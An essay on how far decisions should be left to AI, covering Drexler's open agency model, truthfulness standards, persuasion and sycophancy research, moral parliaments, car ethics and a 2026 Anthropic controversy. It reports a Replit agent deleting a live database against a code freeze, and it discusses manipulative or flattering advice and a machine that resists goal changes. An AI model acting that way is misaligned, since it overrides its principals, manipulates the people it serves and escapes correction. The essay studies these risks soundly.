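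Societies also change their views over time. Evans and colleagues list jury verdicts among the slow judgements that software might predict. If courts replaced juries with a perfect predictor, it would have no new verdicts to learn from, and twenty years later it would still be applying the attitudes of the last people who had served on a jury. A court could avoid this by continuing to hold many jury trials, but it would then save much less of the jurors' time.

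A prediction may also reflect other people's judgement more than the person's own. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) asks of AI that predicts patients' wishes, "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?" Suppose a hospital trains its software on 900 patients from one community, of whom 80% would want a certain treatment, and 100 from another, of whom only 30% would. If the software can't tell the two groups apart, it will be right most often by predicting that every patient wants the treatment. That prediction is right for 75% of patients overall but for only 30% of those in the smaller group.

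More information about each person can reduce this problem. When Park and colleagues' model had only basic facts, its accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. With interviews and surveys, the gap fell to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered when asked twice. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

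The participants in the main 2018 experiment volunteered because they wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. Software trained on their answers might be a reasonable guide to what a careful forecaster would think, but a court would have little reason to trust it to predict a jury's decision.

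## Machines that advise while people decide

Software can do most of the work on a decision and leave the choice to people. This differs from replacing a court's juries with a perfect predictor, which would leave nobody to decide the verdict. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made leaving the choice to people part of a general account of advanced AI.

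Drexler expects a growing collection of AI services, rather than the single agent with goals of its own that people who worry about superintelligent machines often picture. Each service does a particular job, such as translating a book or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. A system translating a chemistry textbook might draw on a vast knowledge of chemistry and human motives, but it only turns one text into another.

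Drexler would let AI act as well as advise. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he says that many useful services are agents, including self-driving cars. But when an action would have a large impact, he wants the system to offer options before it acts.

### Planning a hospital

*The Open Agency Model*, a later essay that Drexler published under a GovAI byline, divides large projects among systems that propose plans, systems that criticise them and systems that carry out the chosen plan. His worked examples are engineering design and medical research, but the scheme would also suit a council with £400 million to spend on a new hospital. For the hospital, people would choose at each of five stages.

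| Stage | What the AI systems do | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Ask the council what it wants and point out what it may have forgotten | The aims, the budget and what the plans must avoid |
| Requirements | Turn the aims into exact targets, such as travel times | Whether the targets capture what they meant |
| Plans | Draw up competing plans, simulate them and look for flaws | Which plan to build |
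| Construction | Order materials and schedule builders, each within a budget and deadline | Whether to take steps that nobody can undo, such as demolishing the old hospital |
| Monitoring | Compare the results with the plan | Whether to change the plan |

The choice of requirements is easy to overlook. If a system defines "easy to reach" as a short average drive, every plan that follows may fail to serve residents who have no car.

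Suppose four plans remain after the simulations.

| Plan | Cost | Beds | Residents over 30 minutes from emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital on the edge of the city | £370m | 620 | 90,000 |
| One hospital in the centre | £400m | 560 | 50,000 |
| One hospital in the centre, older design | £400m | 540 | 55,000 |
| Two smaller hospitals | £395m | 480 | 20,000 |

The systems can drop the older design, because the other central hospital costs the same and does better in both remaining columns. Choosing among the other three means deciding how many beds justify a longer journey for some residents. A calculation can settle this only if somebody has already decided how to weigh beds against travel. Drexler points out that people's preferences don't necessarily fit any consistent formula, which is a good reason to leave this choice to them even if the systems are better at everything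 else.

### Advice with nothing to gain from being followed

A skilled adviser can control a decision without making it. Drexler's answer depends on what developers train the adviser to achieve. Suppose a system expects the two smaller hospitals to save 30 lives a year and the central one to save 20. It also expects the council to accept a recommendation of the two hospitals with a probability of 40%, and of the central one with a probability of 90%. If its developers reward it for lives actually saved, and rejected advice saves nobody, the expected reward is:

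probability that the council accepts × lives saved if it does

The expected reward is 0.4 × 30 = 12 for the two hospitals and 0.9 × 20 = 18 for the central one, so the system would recommend the central hospital, which is the worse plan. It could get a higher expected reward by recommending the two hospitals and hiding their running costs. If this raised the chance of acceptance to 95%, the expected reward would be 28.5.

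Drexler proposes rewarding advice for the results it would have if people followed it. The reward then does not depend on how likely people are to accept the advice. The two hospitals score 30 however likely the council is to agree, so hiding their costs does not increase the system's reward.

This removes an incentive for manipulation, but it doesn't reward honesty, so it wouldn't correct misleading habits that a system had picked up elsewhere in its training. The reward is also hard to measure, because developers see results only for advice that people took. If developers judge a health app's advice by the health of the users who followed it, the app can score well by giving advice that only the healthiest users will follow.

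Drexler worries more about competition. If developers succeed by selling the advice customers like best, he expects that advice to often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. The council can't tell from a persuasive report how developers trained the system that wrote it, so it also needs a standard for judging the report itself.

### Lies and negligent falsehoods

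*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes a standard for what AI systems say, whatever their motives. Six of the paper's eight authors were at FHI.

A human lie is usually a falsehood that the speaker doesn't believe and tells to deceive. Because it is often unclear whether an AI system believes or intends anything, Evans and colleagues define an AI lie by how the system came to make the statement. They count a falsehood as a lie if it was strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. A sales system that learns which claims lead to purchases could tell such lies even if its developers never meant it to deceive anyone.

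Selection of this kind is hard to prove too, so the proposed standard is broader. It rules out negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. One example is a hat-selling system's claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. A claim counts as negligent if almost all similar systems would have given a more accurate answer or said that they didn't know, so an investigator doesn't have to find out whether the system was lying or careless.

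Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this. Nobody had to show that the chatbot meant to deceive the passenger, since the airline could easily have given it the correct policy.

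Evans and colleagues also consider requiring AI systems to be honest, that is, to state only what they believe. They think this rule would be too easy to evade. It would miss two cases that a rule requiring true statements would cover. First, training that rewards a system both for honesty and for stating a profitable falsehood could lead it to believe the falsehood. Second, a company could keep the facts from the part of the system that talks to customers, much as a firm might keep them from a spokesperson, who then sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false.

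Laws against human falsehoods often require proof of intent, harm or both. Evans and colleagues think a stricter rule for machines would be easier to apply, because checking a statement is usually simpler than tracing the harm it did. It would also restrict freedom less than the same rule for people, who may need to lie to protect their privacy, a reason that doesn't apply to a hat seller's software.

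### Who would judge what is true?

Evans and colleagues suggest two kinds of institution: certifiers that test systems before release, and adjudicators that examine particular statements afterwards. Certifiers would miss some problems. If a system states a negligent falsehood in one answer out of 1,000, certifiers would need thousands of test questions to measure the rate. The system might also behave differently with real users.

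Adjudicators would have to decide whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, and whether an AI system could have detected this at the time. In one method, both the adjudicators and a group of benchmark AI systems rate the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and it counts as negligent only if both ratings fall below a set threshold, say 0.3. If new research refutes a medical claim a month after an AI system made it, the adjudicators might rate the claim 0.1, but benchmark systems using the older evidence might rate it 0.8. The claim would then be false but not negligent. The weakness of this method is that language models often share errors, so a mistake that every benchmark system makes would not count as negligent either.

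Any body with the power to judge truth could become a censor. Evans and colleagues compare the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and describe how it could happen gradually. A government appoints sympathetic judges, whose rulings become precedents. AI systems that those judges approved then help to decide later cases, so the original bias persists. Controls on machines might also spread to people, for instance if society came to expect everyone to have an AI assistant vouch for what they say.

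Their main safeguard is to let AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They would treat a ban on expressing an opinion, even with caveats, as a warning sign. They also want rulings to be based on evidence instead of precedent, and suggest having several judging bodies or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia. Several bodies would be harder for one group to control completely, but they would give someone more chances to capture at least one.

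Caveats protect unpopular opinions, but the judges still decide which statements need one. A government that controlled the judges could let AI systems say that unemployment was rising but make every system add that experts dispute this, while letting official claims go out without a caveat.

### Choosing from someone else's list

The standard deliberately does not cover deception through true statements. Every figure in the hospital table could be correct even if the systems had omitted a plan to refurbish the existing building. The council would then choose freely among three plans without considering the one it might have preferred.

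A reader of *The Open Agency Model* commented that choosing one of four billion proposals conveys only 32 bits of information about what people want, while a detailed proposal contains thousands. A choice among three hospitals conveys about 1.6 bits. Nearly everything in the chosen plan therefore comes from the systems that wrote it. The reader suggests having people compare many successive drafts to give their preferences more influence.

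Drexler's scheme reduces the problem by having independent systems compete to propose and criticize plans. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the adviser follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the client's mind. A truthful system that knew about the refurbishment could not simply answer no. But someone has to think of asking, and people have little reason to question an adviser they like and trust.

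Recent experiments show how strongly conversation can steer a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants shopped with a chatbot. When it only placed sponsored products first, they chose a sponsored product 26.8% of the time, not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When it also tried to persuade them, they chose one 55.5% of the time, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote some products. These participants valued their choices at least as much as those who had not faced persuasion. A customer's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an adviser left the choice to the customer.

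*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far conversations with AI moved people's political opinions. The average shift was 9.4 percentage points. For a system designed to be as persuasive as possible, the estimated shift was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The most persuasive systems also made many inaccurate claims, but these may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. A truthfulness standard might therefore remove the false claims and leave most of the persuasive power.

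Human experts may not be able to counter an AI's persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts. Participants held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders had to type their own messages.

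These systems were all trying to persuade, but an adviser can also distort a decision by agreeing with the person making it, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict with a model that either flattered them or did not. On the study's rating scales, those who were flattered were 2.1 points more convinced that they were in the right and 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 0.8 points more inclined to use it again. The effect on their willingness to use it again was much smaller when the model had a more human-like manner, but the effects on the conflict hardly changed. The results support Drexler's fear about competition, since a company that trains its models to bring users back could end up rewarding flattery.

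### When the advice is wrong

People who are meant to catch an AI adviser's mistakes may be bad at it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected 28% of the right advice and only 39% of the wrong advice. They followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in about 64% of trials, less than the 75% they would have reached by always following the advice.

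A richer display made people more trusting of the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Between the first and fourth versions of the display, the share of right advice that they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

Li and colleagues explain why more explanation from the same system may not help. A reference to a nonexistent paper can look exactly like a genuine one, and a reader can tell them apart only by searching for the paper. They cite a finding that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 referred to a work that does not exist. A council that doubts a cost estimate would likewise learn more from a builder's quote than from a longer report by the software that produced it.

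People with an AI adviser may do less of this checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people who had access to AI while answering medical questions checked facts significantly less and did worse. It also warns of the opposite mistake, rejecting predictions from systems much more accurate than the people using them.

These results concern questions that have a right answer. They give reason to doubt that the council would notice a wrong cost estimate, but no reason to take away its choice between beds and travel times. A person's choice is most valuable where the options serve different aims, and letting a machine settle moral questions as well raises further problems. On matters of fact, an independent check may protect people better than the power to reject the advice.

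A council that always approves the plan an AI ranks first may in practice have handed the decision to the AI, like a loan officer who has ninety seconds for each file. The council could find out by occasionally putting a seriously flawed plan at the top of the list, before anything depends on the choice, and seeing whether anyone objects. The exercise would also help members keep their skill at judging plans.

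### Time to choose

Even a council that judges plans well may lose its role if rivals decide faster. Drexler accepts that this will happen with what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a delay can mean defeat or a loss. He thinks it is much less likely with strategic decisions, because people have time to make them and mistakes are more serious. In his view, a machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by choosing for themselves.

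He adds that a strategy chosen slowly can still provide for a fast response. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for a counterstrike within a very short time. If a surprise did call for a new strategy at once, a leader could glance at a list of good options and make a "gut choice".

Having machines advise while people decide works less well in a crisis than it seems to. Officials who approve a response in advance have to choose without knowing the circumstances, and if they give the system wide discretion to adapt, the system makes the important decision. Gut choices from a list are also the easiest for whoever writes the list to steer.

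Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategic one. When a haulage firm leaves its routes and prices to software, each choice is tactical, but together the choices can determine which towns still get deliveries.

Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because giving it up would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits. This is plausible for presidents and chief executives, but it doesn't protect a loan officer, whose decisions the bank's directors can hand to software while still making their own.

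### From choosing plans to approving finished work

By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out long chains of tasks, especially in software. Li and colleagues cite Google's report that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve, but warn that checking is already falling behind output.

Drexler thinks recent developments support his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he notes that developers now build systems from many components, and argues that "agentic" workflows organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. This fairly describes a coding agent told to fix one fault, but limits on a task help only if the agent keeps to them. Li and colleagues mention a case in which the people in charge had frozen code changes, but an agent made by the company Replit overrode that decision and deleted a live database without authorisation.

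Commenters on *The Open Agency Model* also questioned whether dividing the work makes it safer. One pointed out that developers could also give a single agent a budget and a deadline, and that a group of well-behaved parts can still drift towards a bad result, as a company of decent people can. This suggests that Drexler's scheme gets its safety mainly from its limits and the points where people decide, which developers could also build into a single agent.

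Li and colleagues calculate how far apart checks on an agent's work can be. If each step of a task has a probability p of being correct when all the earlier steps were, the probability that L steps in a row are correct is at least pᴸ. If p is 0.95 and the user wants at least a 50% chance that the agent has made no mistake before the next check, the checks can be at most 13 steps apart. A task of 100 steps would need eight checks. If each check leaves correct work alone and corrects 99% of the faulty stretches, the risk that any mistake gets through is at most 3.8%.

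The same formula shows that better agents need fewer human checks. If p rises to 0.99, the checks can be 68 steps apart, so a person who used to look at the work eight times would look only twice. Fewer checks may be reasonable for routine code, but a fixed interval does not reflect which steps matter most, and Li and colleagues say that a check must also come before any irreversible action. They conclude that machines can take over routine checking, while people must still authorise the goals and any changes to them.

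That leaves people with less choice than Drexler wanted them to have. An engineer who reviews a finished change can reject it, but the agent may have chosen among possible designs without showing anyone the alternatives. To restore that choice, a company could require its agents to present two or three designs before they write a large change. This would take some time, and a firm whose rivals skipped the step would be tempted to skip it too.

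## Leaving moral questions to a machine

An engineer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but there is no agreed test for whether a moral judgement is right. Drexler would leave such judgements to people. Nick Bostrom comes closer to the opposite view in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*. He argues that if a machine reasons far better than people do and is powerful enough to shape the whole future, its makers should let it work out much of what it ought to value.

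### The case against writing down the answer

The makers of a very powerful machine may get only one chance to choose its goal, because the machine could stop anyone from changing it later. Building in the best available moral theory would be risky because, as Bostrom points out, no theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Ordinary moral opinion has also changed a great deal. Crowds in sixteenth-century Paris enjoyed watching cats burn alive, and slavery was legal in the American South until the 1860s. A powerful machine built in 1700 to uphold the values of its day might have kept slavery going forever. Since earlier generations made such terrible mistakes, ours has probably made some too.

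Choosing the right theory wouldn't be enough either. Even if pleasure were the only thing worth having, the makers would still have to decide whether some kinds of pleasure are better than others, how much pleasure outweighs a given pain, and whether two identical minds having the same experience count twice. If they faced ten such choices and had a 90% chance of getting each one right, they would have only about a 35% chance of getting them all right.

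Bostrom's alternative rests on what he calls the principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligent machine's beliefs would probably be more accurate than people's on most subjects, so people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Bostrom applies this to values as well as facts. The makers would give the machine a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a fixed list of values, an approach called indirect normativity. Similarly, parents who set up a trust for a newborn daughter can list what the trustees may buy, or tell them to spend the money on what she would want as a well-informed adult. Compliance with a list is easier to check, but the broader instruction is better suited to a future the parents can't foresee.

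### Three procedures

The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, before FHI existed. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed their views together. It would act only on wishes that it could predict with some confidence and that were broadly shared. It would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer everyone towards one. For example, if most people would reject a world without privacy under these idealised conditions, the machine could prevent one even if they agreed on little else.

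This procedure allows for moral progress. It also gives rival groups less reason to fight over the machine's goal. A devout Catholic and a committed atheist could both accept it, because each expects better-informed people to adopt their view.

Another procedure is to tell the machine to do what is morally right and let it find out what that is. Its makers then don't have to decide whose wishes count, and the machine would still act well if people's idealised wishes turned out to be cruel. But the morally right action might require more than anyone would accept. Bostrom considers the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters, in which case the machine might turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into whatever material produces the most pleasure. He notes that people could keep our own galaxy and still leave a hundred billion others to be used for producing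 pleasure, but a machine that had to do the best thing possible could not let them keep it.

Bostrom's third version uses morality only as a limit. Among morally permissible actions, the machine would choose the one that best fits humanity's extrapolated volition. People could keep their galaxy if morality allows them to favour themselves somewhat. On the strictest moral theories, however, anything less than the best is wrong, so this version would protect people no better than the previous one.

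| Procedure | What the machine works out | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | What people would want after ideal reflection | Their own values as the starting point |
| Moral rightness | What morality requires | Only what morality happens to protect |
| Moral permissibility | What morality allows, and which of those actions people would prefer | Their idealised wishes, within moral limits |

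Bostrom doesn't settle on extrapolated volition or either of the two moral versions. Extrapolated volition requires its makers to get some choices right, such as how much agreement the machine needs before it acts. The two moral versions may fail if there are no moral truths, or if people are badly confused about what "morally right" means. He therefore adds an instruction to the permissibility version telling the machine to shut itself down in a controlled way if either is the case. He also discusses having people review the machine's plans before it carries them out. Since nobody is likely to find the ideal design, he would prefer a reliable one that is sound enough for the machine to detect and repair its own faults.

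The chapter leaves open how engineers would get a machine to follow any of these procedures. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine could not infer people's values from their behaviour alone.

### A parliament of moral theories

A machine told to do what is right might remain unsure what that is. In 2006, Bostrom suggested that a person with this uncertainty should imagine a parliament of moral theories. Bostrom (2009) described the idea as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in an FHI technical report, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

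Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer, the delegates believe that a lottery will follow, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. This false belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain, because the majority expects to lose some of the time.

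Suppose a hospital's software must divide 100 doses of a scarce drug. It assigns 40% credence to the view that it should save the most lives, 35% to the view that it should help the sickest first, and 25% to the view that everyone should have an equal chance. The scores below rate each option by each view's own standard.

| Option | Most lives (40 delegates) | Sickest first (35) | Equal chances (25) |
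|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those most likely to recover | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Treat the sickest | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Hold an equal lottery | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Hold a lottery with better odds for the sickest and for those most likely to recover | 75 | 70 | 80 |

If the software followed only its most likely theory, it would treat the patients most likely to recover, although that option scores 10 or less under the other two theories, which together hold 60% of its credence. In the parliament, the delegates work out what score to expect if each group votes for its own favourite. For the "most lives" delegates, this is 0.4 × 100 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 30 = 54.5. The other groups can expect 42.5 and 32.5. All three do better with the weighted lottery, so they have good reason to agree on it.

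They would have a reason to agree even if one theory had a clear majority. With credences of 60%, 25% and 15%, the "most lives" delegates could expect 69.5 without a deal, which is still less than 75. But the delegates must be bound by their promises. In the original example, once the others have promised to vote for the weighted lottery, the "most lives" delegates can raise their expected score to 85 by going back to their favourite. The designer of an imaginary parliament can rule this out.

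Following the most likely theory also makes the outcome depend on how finely theories are divided. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise overall welfare, and 10% in egoism, the view that they should serve only themselves. If the 90% is split equally between ten variants of utilitarianism, each has only 9%, so egoism wins. In the parliament, utilitarians can vote together no matter how many variants they represent.

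The main alternative to the moral parliament is to score every option under every theory, multiply each score by the credence in that theory, and add up the results. This takes account of how much is at stake, but a theory with extreme scores can dominate the total. Suppose someone gives just 0.1% credence to a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. A drive that kills 2,000 insects would then count as much as killing two people. This approach also needs a common scale for theories that may have nothing in common. The parliament avoids both problems because each theory gets delegates in proportion to the credence in it, however extreme its scores are.

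An example from Newberry and Ord shows how much guesswork is involved in predicting the bargaining. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a plain ban on pork. Newberry and Ord think that her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the delegates for the first two views prefer the linguine to the curry, and those who forbid pork don't object to either. Only the delegates who count all animals, a tenth of the total, have a reason to insist on curry, and it isn't obvious that they could persuade the rest.

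A parliament's decisions can also be inconsistent. Suppose three equally likely theories rank options A, B and C as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If they vote between A and B first, then between the winner and C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins. Software that chose the order of the votes could therefore determine the result without changing the credences. Newberry and Ord note that putting every decision to the parliament at once would remove the inconsistency, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree on.

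### Who should choose a car's ethics?

Self-driving cars raise the same questions on a smaller scale, because they sometimes have to make choices that would be moral decisions if a human driver made them. Philosophers' standard example is a trolley problem, in which the car can avoid hitting several people only by hitting someone else. Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin, both then at FHI, proposed an answer in a conference abstract printed in Romportl, Ircing and colleagues (2013), *Beyond AI*. They call such a car a moral proxy, because it acts on someone's moral views without being a moral agent itself. They argue that manufacturers should offer cars with different ethical profiles, within limits, and let users choose the one closest to their settled convictions.

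Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin want to keep moral responsibility as close to the user as possible. If the manufacturer sets every car's ethics, a woman who would rather die than run over a child may have to ride in a car that protects her at the child's expense. She can't act on her convictions when they matter a great deal. If users could choose their car's ethical profile, a society could also start using self-driving cars before its members agree about trolley problems, which they may never do.

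People disagree a good deal about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. MIT Media Lab's *Your future car's moral compass* reports that between June 2016 and December 2017, more than four million people visited the Moral Machine, a website where they judged such cases. Most wanted cars to spare people over animals and more lives over fewer, but the strength of their preferences varied between countries.

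Letting buyers choose whom their cars protect can endanger pedestrians, who have no say in the choice. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* introduces research on this problem, which the researchers call a social dilemma. People in their surveys generally approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers. Suppose there are 1,000 emergencies in which a car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. If every buyer chooses a car that protects its passenger, 2,000 people die, compared with 1,000 if all cars must protect the pedestrians. People who are passengers and pedestrians equally often would all be safer if every car had to protect the pedestrians, though none of them would choose that rule for their own car.

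The interests of one user can also look different from those of everyone together. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether such a machine should act on behalf of its user or of those who control many machines, such as designers and regulators. Suppose a setting on a self-driving car saves a minute on each trip by pulling out into smaller gaps, but adds a 1 in 50 million chance of a death each time. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year might accept the extra yearly risk of 1 in 50,000. A regulator responsible for 10 billion trips a year would expect 200 more deaths. Both calculations are correct, so better information won't settle whether the car should act for the user or the regulator.

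These examples suggest a rule for the limits that Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin leave open. Users could choose to take on more risk to protect others, but not to shift risk onto others. The woman could then have the car she wants. The rule would not cover every case, since she may have her own children in the back seat.

Users are also less responsible for what a car does than their choice of profile may suggest. Someone who picks "balanced" from a menu in a showroom may have little idea what the car will do on a wet road three years later. If the manufacturer could point to that choice after a crash, the user would take the blame for the engineers' decisions.

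Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that many other design choices in automated vehicles matter far more morally than trolley problems. A car has to adjust how much room it leaves cyclists thousands of times, and may never face a trolley problem. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases. The two views are compatible. Leaving a cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer but delays the passenger, so someone still has to decide how to weigh their interests. Trolley cases isolate that decision, but a regulator would save more lives by starting with how much room cars leave cyclists.

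### Deferring to a judge nobody can follow

A regulator can count crashes to find out whether a car's settings make cyclists safer. There is no similar way to check a purely moral conclusion. Suppose a superintelligent machine announces that keeping pets is seriously wrong, and that its reasons are too complex for anyone to follow. From the announcement alone, people could not tell whether the machine had discovered a moral truth, made a mistake, or followed a goal that its makers specified badly.

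In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so its intelligence is no evidence that it cares about finding the right answer. People would have good reason to defer to it on moral questions only if they had first established, without its help, that its makers had given it the right procedure for answering them.

People who reject every moral conclusion they dislike would lose most of the benefit of asking a machine. Someone in 1700, for example, might have found a machine's condemnation of slavery absurd. People already defer to surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow, but a surgeon's patients want to get better and can find out how earlier patients did. People have no such record to check when a machine tells them what they should want.

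People could treat a machine's moral conclusions as arguments to consider, and adopt them only once convinced. This would be slower than deferring to the machine, and experiments on AI persuasion show that people can be convinced for bad reasons. They would have a better chance of finding the flaws if independent systems criticised one another's arguments, as Drexler proposes for plans. The slower approach would also keep people in practice at moral reasoning, which they would need if the machine failed.

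### Who authorised it, and whose wishes count?

A machine with correct moral views might still lack the authority to rule. Under coherent extrapolated volition, it would act on its prediction of what people would want if they were wiser. Those wishes would be people's own, but they would never have expressed them, and predicting that someone would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. If the machine overruled 90% of living people because their wiser selves would disagree with them, they could reasonably object that nobody had asked them.

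A defender could reply that no real government has everyone's consent either, and that today's elections give no vote to people not yet born, whose interests the machine might consider more fairly than voters do. This is a good reason to give those interests more weight, but voters can remove a government that gets the balance wrong. In *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that policy on superintelligence should give extra weight to process, efficiency, the allocation of benefits, and population. They also argue that everyone should share in the benefits, partly because everyone bears the risk. Sharing the benefits would compensate people for the risk but would not give them a say in whether to take it.

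The parliamentary approach doesn't give the machine authority either, although it sounds democratic. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* separates what to do when you are unsure about morality from what to do when other people disagree with you. Suppose 30% of a country's citizens hold a religious view to which the machine gives 2% credence. They might have about 30 of every 100 seats in an elected parliament, but their view would have only two in the machine's imaginary one. Because the imaginary parliament would represent the machine's own doubts, the citizens would still need a real one.

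Someone must also decide whose wishes the machine extrapolates from. The group could be every living adult, or it could also include children, future people, the dead and animals. Bostrom recognises that people outside the group may fare badly unless those inside it happen to care about them. The makers would have to choose the group before the machine could advise them, since its answer might depend on the choice.

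The outcome also depends on how much agreement the machine requires. Suppose 98% of people's idealised selves would want it to end famine, and 60% would want it to end factory farming. With a 90% threshold, it would end famine but leave the farms alone, while a 55% threshold would let it close the farms too, against the idealised wishes of 40% of humanity. A high threshold protects minorities from the machine, but it leaves existing wrongs in place, including those done to anyone whose wishes don't count. Nobody knows whether people with very different upbringings would come to agree even under ideal conditions. If they wouldn't, the machine would either do very little or impose one group's values on another.

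### Taking time to decide

With all three procedures, a mistake could last forever. A bank can replace its lending software and a country can repeal a law, but people may be unable to correct a machine that controls the whole future. Indirect normativity lowers this risk by letting the machine revise its estimate of what is valuable, but if the procedure itself is wrong, the machine may keep following it.

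Toby Ord prefers to postpone the decision about what kind of future would be best. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future, then spend as long as it needs on the question, perhaps centuries. He calls this period the long reflection. Philosophers would have an important part in it, but Ord wants the discussion to be open to everyone, and people would go on with their ordinary lives. He thinks humanity should be confident enough about its broad aims before it takes any step that could permanently fix much of the future, though it need not answer every question before doing anything ambitious.

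Ord accepts Bostrom's premise that present moral views are probably wrong in places, but proposes that people do most of the thinking. They could still change their minds and would understand their conclusions. The delay might also matter little compared with what is at stake. If humanity's future could last a million years, spending 500 years on the decision would take 0.05% of it.

A long delay would harm some people, however. Someone with a disease that a powerful machine could cure next year would not benefit from a better decision in 500 years. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been a research associate at FHI, objected that stopping everyone from taking irreversible steps for so long would require something like a world government, which might never give up its power. Reflection could also end in a bad consensus, particularly if the people in charge chose which views others heard.

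Humanity can get some of the benefit without a centuries-long pause. It can use AI to cure diseases while refusing to give any system authority that nobody could take back. For example, a legislature could let software run part of a country's health service for five years and require a new vote to continue. This works only if the country keeps enough trained people to take over again, which would become harder if human influence gradually faded, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

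### The dispute of November 2026

For years, mostly philosophers and AI safety researchers argued about whether to leave moral questions to machines. In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies took up the question in public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people inside the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making to superintelligent systems. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give such systems authority. They thought that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can clearly cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person.

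Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

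Amodei replied the same day. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination. He opposed AI governing society, but thought it was often desirable for AI to complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to supervise AI that helps to build more powerful AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report.

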